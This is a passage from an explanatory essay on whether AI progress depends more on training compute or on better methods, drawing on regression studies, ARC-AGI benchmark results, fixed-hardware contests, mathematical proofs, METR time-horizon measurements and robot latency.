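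The developer term measures what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", the efficiency of one company's methods compared with those of small developers. Microsoft's methods were estimated to be about 60 times as efficient, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Microsoft's figure should be treated with some caution, because its small Phi models were trained partly on text written by larger models, and the compute figures don't include those larger models.

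Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and the developer explained 14%, while nearly half remained unexplained. After allowing for compute, date and company, some models still used their compute 41 times as efficiently as others. The difference may reflect the human ingenuity Brooks wrote about, but it could also come from specialized training or luck.

### The best models and the cheapest models

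Compute looks far more important for the leading models. Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They also compared two models that scored about the same, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B. The changes in log-odds were:

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
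|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Other features of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, and had about 5,000 times the training compute. By this calculation, the extra compute was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also calculated the share of each model's performance that came from compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. They based their conclusion that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier on these shares. The change between two models is easier to interpret, because a single model's share depends on the chosen baseline.

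Minitron 4B scored 18.0%, slightly better than Flan-UL2's 16.6%, with a fiftieth of the compute. Better methods made up for the smaller amount of compute, and about half of that improvement came from methods that Nvidia's competitors didn't share. When small developers are included, the fall in compute is about 8,000-fold.

The two comparisons favor different explanations partly because only one of them holds the score fixed. When the score is fixed, a fall in the compute needed to reach it can only come from something other than compute, so all the progress is attributed to better methods by design. At the frontier nothing is fixed, and most of the progress is attributed to whichever factor changed more. Developers multiplied their compute by 5,000 while shared methods improved 7.5-fold, so compute would account for most of the progress even if methods were improving very fast.

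One way to judge whether speed held Llama 2 back is to estimate how it would have scored if only its compute or only its methods had changed. According to the regression, Llama 2 70B would have scored about 89% with GPT-4.5's compute and its own methods, and about 46% with its own compute and the shared methods of late 2024. Nobody has trained either model. The regression also assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, which the training experiments contradict. Mertens and colleagues checked this assumption and found that the benefit of compute seemed to grow over time, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure.

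The compute figures have a more serious problem. Mertens and colleagues calculated them using the usual rule of six operations per adjustable number per token. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so the researchers relied on a website's estimates for that model. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, at 73.2%. Its compute seemed to be about 80 times Llama 2 70B's, which would account for 1.5 of the 1.8 increase in log-odds.

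But that figure doesn't reflect DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about an eighteenth of the model's adjustable numbers for each token. Its actual training compute was only about four times Llama 2 70B's. At the published rate of 0.79 for each tenfold increase, a fourfold increase accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8, though recounting the compute of all models of this type would change the rate somewhat. The same mistake may partly explain why DeepSeek's methods look so ordinary in the study.

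Even if the figure for GPT-4.5 is also eighteen times too high, compute would still account for about 1.9 of the 2.5, so it probably explains most of the difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. But DeepSeek-V3 made up much of that difference mainly through better methods, and 80% to 90% is too high as a general figure for leading models.

The result for small models has a similar weakness. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a network of 15 billion adjustable numbers and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens. The study's compute figure for Minitron matches the retraining alone. Training the original network took hundreds of times as much compute, more than Flan-UL2 took. A company that already has a large model can make a good small one with little additional compute, but the result doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same score from scratch with a fiftieth of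 the compute.

The study also excludes reasoning models, because there were no data on how much compute they use when answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models for which they had scores, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it remained the largest factor.

### Why the yearly rates disagree

The gap between average models and the cheapest ones explains much of the disagreement about how fast methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only the models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any before them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. The compute needed for a given level fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another. The main estimates now are:

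| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Most efficient image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | About a hundred image networks | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | Test scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, fixed score | Small models of major developers | about 14-fold |
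| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The highest rates are for matching models that already exist. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can copy published methods, train on that model's answers or cut down a larger network. A developer trying to do something for the first time has none of these options. The higher rates also include training after the text-prediction stage, which the older estimates leave out. The lower rates are more relevant to whether machines lack speed or methods at the limit of what AI can do.

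*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts yearly growth at 1.5-fold for the compute a dollar buys, 2.5-fold for spending on compute and 3-fold for methods. Together these multiply to about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods contribute 45% of that growth, spending 38% and better hardware 17%. If methods improve 6-fold a year, as a newer estimate suggests, their share rises to 58%.

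In the last decade, developers got most of their extra compute by buying more chips rather than waiting for better ones. The laboratories Moravec described, by contrast, used the gains from better hardware to buy cheaper machines. Part of the apparent slowness of AI in 2012 therefore came from unwillingness to spend money on an unproven idea.

### Whether it takes compute to find better methods

All these studies treat method and compute as separate. If researchers need compute to find better methods, some of the progress credited to methods is due to compute. MIT FutureTech argues that better hardware leads to both new ideas and more data. Successful large experiments show which ideas are worth pursuing, attract researchers and investors, and give people a reason to invent methods that use a lot of compute. Cheap computers also put hundreds of millions of people online, which made possible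 the huge collections of text that language models learn from.

The history of neural networks fits this argument well. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation long before it caught on, but they had no machines on which it could do anything impressive. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote in a 1990 review of thirty years of neural network research that slow computers kept the networks relatively small. But some ideas came long after the hardware they needed. The workstation of 1989 was fast enough to train Karpathy's improved digit reader, but that reader used dropout, which nobody published until 2012.

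In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. This is very little for a modern company, so Barnett concluded that a limit on compute would probably not slow the search for methods dramatically. It is still a huge amount by the standards of the older dispute, since a laboratory computer of the 1970s would have needed millions of years to train GPT-2.

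His count may also understate how much compute it takes to find new ideas. It includes the experiments behind successful innovations, but researchers also need compute for ideas that fail and for testing whether ideas still work at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments and training runs that never became products. A company would be unlikely to use so much compute on experiments if its researchers could find good methods without them.

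Economists ask whether compute and researchers can replace each other. If they are good substitutes, a company that can't get more chips can keep up its progress by hiring more people, but if they are complements, the extra people will mostly wait for computing time. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by comparing staff and compute at four leading AI companies as the relative cost of the two changed. Compute and researchers came out as good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but as strong complements in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

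More data of the same kind may not help much. Each year, leading companies have increased their staff about two- to threefold and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so the record contains hardly any examples of one growing without the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest either giving teams random amounts of compute and staff, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

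### Progress on a fixed set of machines

Cunningham and colleagues study a modern version of McCarthy's idea that existing machines could do far more. They ask whether progress could keep speeding up if the supply of compute stopped growing but AI systems did more and more of the research into better methods.

In their model, better methods make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research, which leads to better methods. Each round also gets harder because researchers use up the easiest ideas. Progress keeps accelerating only if

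(return to research) × (research gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained from better methods) > 1

They take the return to research to be about 1, because methods and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 points to the index. Unless that gain also doubles the amount of research, the next doubling will take longer than the last, so each extra point has to increase research by at least 15%.

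The available evidence suggests less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain, but they expect the gain per point to rise, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

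The conclusion depends heavily on the disputed statistics. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, with all else equal, the threshold drops to about 7%, and progress would already be speeding itself up. If Whitfill's ninefold correction is right, the threshold rises well above 100%. Tadepalli (2026) had the same problem with a different model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, and the rate at which methods become more efficient caused more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration.

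In one test that held the machines fixed, METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up training in the GPT-2 contest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars of computing per attempt. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labor cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. At least on this task, spending more compute on the agents was a poor substitute for better ideas.

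AI already seems to speed up research substantially at the scale of a whole company. METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

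If METR is right that faster research made a large difference, the supply of chips was not the only thing limiting progress before. That supports the programming claim for recent machines. But the assistants that sped up the research also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with slower or fewer machines would have less of this help, so it would find better methods more slowly.

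## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

The amount of calculation a dollar buys grows by about 40% a year, so slow chips alone can't explain a failure that disappears within months. But the developer may have bought more chips or let the model calculate for longer on each task. The clearest recent case is a set of puzzle games that people could play but AI models couldn't.

### How models learned to play ARC-AGI-3

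The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games on a colored grid. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the leading models, at 0.37%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%.

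ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't count against the score, and the games wait for each move, so they are close to McCarthy's slow-running test. The models of March 2026 played terribly even with this time to think.

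OpenAI's next models improved quickly. On ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

These scores may not all be on the same scale. In March the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize later described it as the median player who finished the level. An easier standard raises scores, but it would have to allow about 14 times as many actions to account for the whole difference between 0.37% and 70.3%. It also wouldn't raise the score on levels that a model never finished.

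OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The standard setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's adapted setup kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test and offers them to all its programming customers.

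ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also varied how much the model reasoned before acting. These are the scores on hidden games and the cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
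| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning helped in the standard setup, but switching to the adapted setup helped far more. The adapted setup with reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher than the standard setup at maximum effort. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both setups, probably because a model that has worked out the rules needs fewer moves.

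The failed runs weren't short of calculation by human standards either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the hidden set had 55 games when an earlier model was tested. If it still had 55, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, enough to buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP on rented H100 chips. Human testers spent about ten minutes on a game, and by Carlsmith's central estimate a brain does 6 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, about 500 times less. OpenAI's prices cover more than chips, so the real ratio is probably well below 500, but even a ratio of 50 would mean the model used more calculation than a brain. The low-effort run, which scored 17.5%, cost twice as much as the 99.9% run.

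Both models used the standard setup, so the setup can't explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize reports scores, costs, tokens and running times for GPT-6 Astra but no training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from a bigger training run and how much from better training. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the two setups and so overstates the new model's gain.

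A rough calculation suggests that training compute alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold in eight months. OpenAI could have given one model a much larger share of its chips, so this calculation assumes that training compute grew a hundredfold. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. Going from 0.37% to 70.3% adds 6.5, which would take more than a hundred-millionfold increase in compute at that rate. The rate comes from multiple-choice questions and may be quite wrong for games, where a model that almost understands the rules can score almost nothing. For a hundredfold increase to be enough, the rate for games would have to be about four times as high.

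Training on similar tasks is a likelier cause. A comment on Hacker News quotes Chollet as expecting a leading model to master the test in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". It took about six months. Targeted training uses compute, but it also needs practice games, which a faster chip doesn't provide.

### Contests in which the hardware stays the same

ARC Prize also runs contests with fixed hardware. For ARC-AGI-3, each entry gets one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip for nine hours and no internet connection. The winner of the first interim prize, in June 2026, scored 1.21%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) later reached 16.53% under the same limits. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%.

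Banwait thinks most failures begin with how a model perceives the board. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as a table of 4,096 numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 actions. When he gave it a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24. When he also described the shapes and let it write its own search program, it finished in six, fewer than the ten or so a person needs. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the model and the game were the same throughout.

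The contest for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, gives an even cleaner comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained human testers solved each puzzle. Entries run for twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips. The best score on the private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

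So the L4s of 2025 were fast enough to solve most of the puzzles with the programs and models of 2026. This doesn't show whether the computers of 2025 could have produced those models, because the rules don't limit training compute and contestants start from free models that large companies trained on far bigger machines.

One contest entry shows how a time limit and a bad procedure can cause the same failure. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, used Qwen3.8-27B, a free model that reasons at length before answering. The four chips can generate about 62,000 tokens for each grid the model has to solve, and its answers are rarely right when it runs out. The model at first scored 26.81% under the time limit. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the same model without the limit, so more speed would have helped. But Nguyen and Trinh reached 44.03% within the limit,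 mostly by managing the time better and having the model write a program that they could check against the examples. Their changes raised the score about as much as removing the limit did, and even without the limit the original model failed more than half the puzzles.

More training helped only a little. When Nguyen and Trinh trained a smaller model on 1,920 real puzzles, its average score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also generated almost 96,000 artificial puzzles, but no model trained on those did better than the one trained on the real puzzles.

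### Larger models, longer reasoning and tiny networks

The first ARC test, from 2019, used easier puzzles of the same kind, and for years larger models made little progress on it. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4, released between them, took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that turned the example grids into the right answers. The model hadn't changed, so the improvement came from much more calculation at inference and an automatic way to tell good programs from bad ones.

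OpenAI then trained a model, o3, to reason at length by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, totalling about 335,000 tokens, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The training was essential, because an older model would have gained nothing by generating 335,000 tokens of ordinary text. But a much slower machine would have made such long answers impractical. The 172-fold increase in compute added only 12 points, and gains from longer reasoning typically level off in this way, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

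In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that a tiny network, with about 7 million adjustable numbers, could solve many of the same puzzles. The network writes a draft answer, then repeatedly updates a set of working notes and corrects the draft. It scored about 45% on the first ARC test and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than many language models thousands of times its size. Her paper *Less is More* won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards that year.

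The network's abilities are very narrow. It can't process language, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate versions for Sudoku and for mazes. It also needs more computation than its size suggests, because each answer takes many passes through the network and training uses many altered copies of every puzzle. Training took about three days on four H100s, or up to 10^21 FLOP, which is about as much as GPT-2's training took.

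Later small networks needed much less computing. Cognizant's specialized network, which solves about 76% of the first test's public puzzles, has 75 million adjustable numbers and takes about four hours on one H100 to train and answer the puzzles. The same work would have taken about two months on the two gaming chips that trained AlexNet in 2012, if it had run as efficiently on them and fit in their small memories. So for these puzzles, a good enough method could have run on hardware that a hobbyist owned seven years before Chollet published the test. On ARC-AGI-2, though, the same design solved only about 17% of the puzzles.

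### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

If better methods let old hardware do much more, the price of an ability should fall faster than the price of chips, and it does. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a difficult science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

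Hardware explains only a small part of the fall in price. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation each year, the other causes have to account for a further ninefold fall, which makes hardware's share about 13% on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from smaller networks, better training, software that uses chips more efficiently, and companies accepting lower profits. We can't tell from prices how much each contributes.

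Over a few weeks, cheaper chips explain even less of the fall in cost. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, which was then eleven weeks old, at about 15% of the cost per task. Hardware improving at 40% a year would have cut that cost by about 7% in eleven weeks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newer model also scored higher on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost.

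The cost of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fits the general trend. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% at $0.45 a puzzle, so the cost fell at a rate of about tenfold per year.

A task can be expensive the first time a machine does it, even if the price later falls. o3 was the first model to do well on the original ARC test, and its largest run cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 needed about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel. With o3, OpenAI used extra computation to get a result before it had a better method, much as IBM did with Deep Blue.

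### New mathematics and longer tasks

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, one can choose closed loops in it that together use every line exactly twice.

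In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. A few mathematicians coordinated the project but did not contribute their own expertise. The computing and electricity were worth at least $10 million. At H100 rental prices, $10 million buys about 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of a very large training run, or about 300 years of work for one brain by Carlsmith's central estimate.

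In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, after about six weeks of intense work with Anthropic's AI. Alpöge supplied the original strategy, and the AI later found several surprising and crucial steps. Nobody has published how much compute the work took.

The two proofs seem to have relied on compute to very different degrees. OpenAI got its result in four days by running thousands of agents at once, which might have been impossible on a slower computer. In Alpöge's project, a human decided what was worth trying. Neither group has repeated the work with a tenth of the compute, so nobody knows how much was necessary.

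AI systems have improved just as fast at programming. At the 2025 finals of AtCoder, a programming contest, an OpenAI model came second in the open-ended division, but OpenAI's models were too weak for the division that requires exact solutions. A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). It solved all five problems in the exact division, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

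METR measures progress on longer work by a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling that often means growing about tenfold a year. Cheaper chips could account for at most a small part of that growth, and the rest has to come from more spending on chips and better methods.

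### Why models do worse at research work

AI systems do much worse on work that nobody has reduced to a problem with a checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models in November 2026 on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

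A faster machine would have allowed more second attempts in the ARC contest, where a full second attempt at every puzzle didn't fit into the twelve hours. In ordinary office work, a model can usually make a second attempt in far less time than a person would need for the first. A model that stops after one attempt at such work probably does so because it hasn't learned when its work needs improving, not because the computer is too slow.

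Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the best one. Suppose a model produces a good report 20% of the time. Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one good report. If the model can't identify a good one and chooses at random, its chance of submitting a good report is still 20%. A model that rates its own work above better human work may be worse at judging reports than at writing them.

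Much of machines' current success is in tasks where a computer can check the answers. It can verify a formal proof, or test a program for an ARC puzzle on the puzzle's examples, so more calculation produces more right answers. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research finding matters. Computers a thousand times faster would probably do little for research of that kind until models get better at judging what matters, through better training or human help.

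The lack of new ideas is harder to assess. A faster computer could try many more unusual combinations, as Moravec wanted, and this kind of search has worked in mathematics, but something would still have to judge the attempts. A much larger training run might give a model better judgment. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real work, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on its index of many tests. If raw capacity determined both results, the two should have done about equally well on the real work too, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the companies trained them.

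ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. If models fail it at first and pass within months, as they did with the games, the same questions about setup, training and compute will apply.

### Learning on the job

People get better at a job as they do it. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it can learn from its work only by rereading saved notes or earlier conversations. This can help a lot. In the games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

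Models can also improve by practicing and rewriting their own tools. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a match at the fighting game Mortal Kombat II for which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each built a program to control a fighter. After two practice games, both models studied the recordings. Claude took about 40 minutes, twice as long as GPT, and discovered that one of its punches had never worked because the fighter first had to crouch for seven frames. Claude won the match six games to none. The knowledge it gained from practice was stored in its files, not in the model.

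To learn permanently, a model has to change its adjustable numbers. Suppose a model uses 100 billion of them for each token and reads or writes a million tokens in a working day. By the usual rule of six operations per number per token, training on that day's work once would take

6 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

or ten minutes of an H100's peak speed. The network would have to be spread over several chips, and one pass might not be enough, but even a hundred passes would take less than a day's work for one chip. Speed is hardly the obstacle.

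The difficulty is getting the right lesson from so little experience. Networks that train on a narrow set of new examples tend to lose some of what they learned before, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. The model also has to select which of the day's events to learn from, and the company has to keep the model from learning a customer's secrets or mistakes. For small, well-defined tasks, such learning already works on modest hardware. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 briefly retrained its network on the examples in each new puzzle, and did this for all the hidden puzzles within twelve hours on four L4 GPUs.

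### Robots and the time they have to respond

The models could play the Mortal Kombat match only because the organizer's program paused the game five times a second and gave them up to 20 seconds for each decision, so a second of fighting could take 100 seconds. A robot trying to catch a falling glass doesn't get that extra time.

Models that control robots are much faster than that, because they are smaller and don't write out their reasoning. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0, with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers, took 73 milliseconds to turn three camera images into movements on an RTX 4090, a gaming chip. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so π0's speed is respectable. But the chip can draw 450 watts, which is a lot for a battery.

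But π0 plans 50 movements at once and, on a robot that makes 50 movements a second, carries out 25 of them before it looks again and makes a new plan. By then the images are more than half a second old, and an object moving at ten centimeters a second has gone more than five centimeters. Much shorter delays hurt performance in the tests by Wen and colleagues. A faster chip would let the robot look more often.

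A different design can also save time. Helix, which the robot company Figure announced in 2025, runs entirely on low-power chips inside a humanoid robot. A network with 7 billion adjustable numbers interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A smaller network, with 80 million, uses the larger one's latest output to update the robot's movements 200 times a second. Nervous systems divide the work in a similar way, with fast reflexes and slower decisions.

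Speed is a much bigger obstacle when a robot has to reason through a problem. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, can read about 273 billion bytes a second from memory. To produce each token, it must read almost all of the model. With a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, stored at one byte per number, it can therefore produce only about ten tokens a second. At that rate, the 62,000 tokens that Nguyen and Trinh could use on one grid would take an hour and three-quarters. Producing several tokens each time it reads the model might make it two or three times faster, but that would still be too slow for a robot that has to deal with a pan on fire.

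The robot could send the problem to a data center instead. When Physical Intelligence ran π0 on a separate computer, the wireless connection added only 13 milliseconds of delay, but a robot that relies on this can't solve such problems when it loses the signal. A faster onboard computer also wouldn't help π0's successor with the kitchen chores it fails even when nothing around it changes while it computes.
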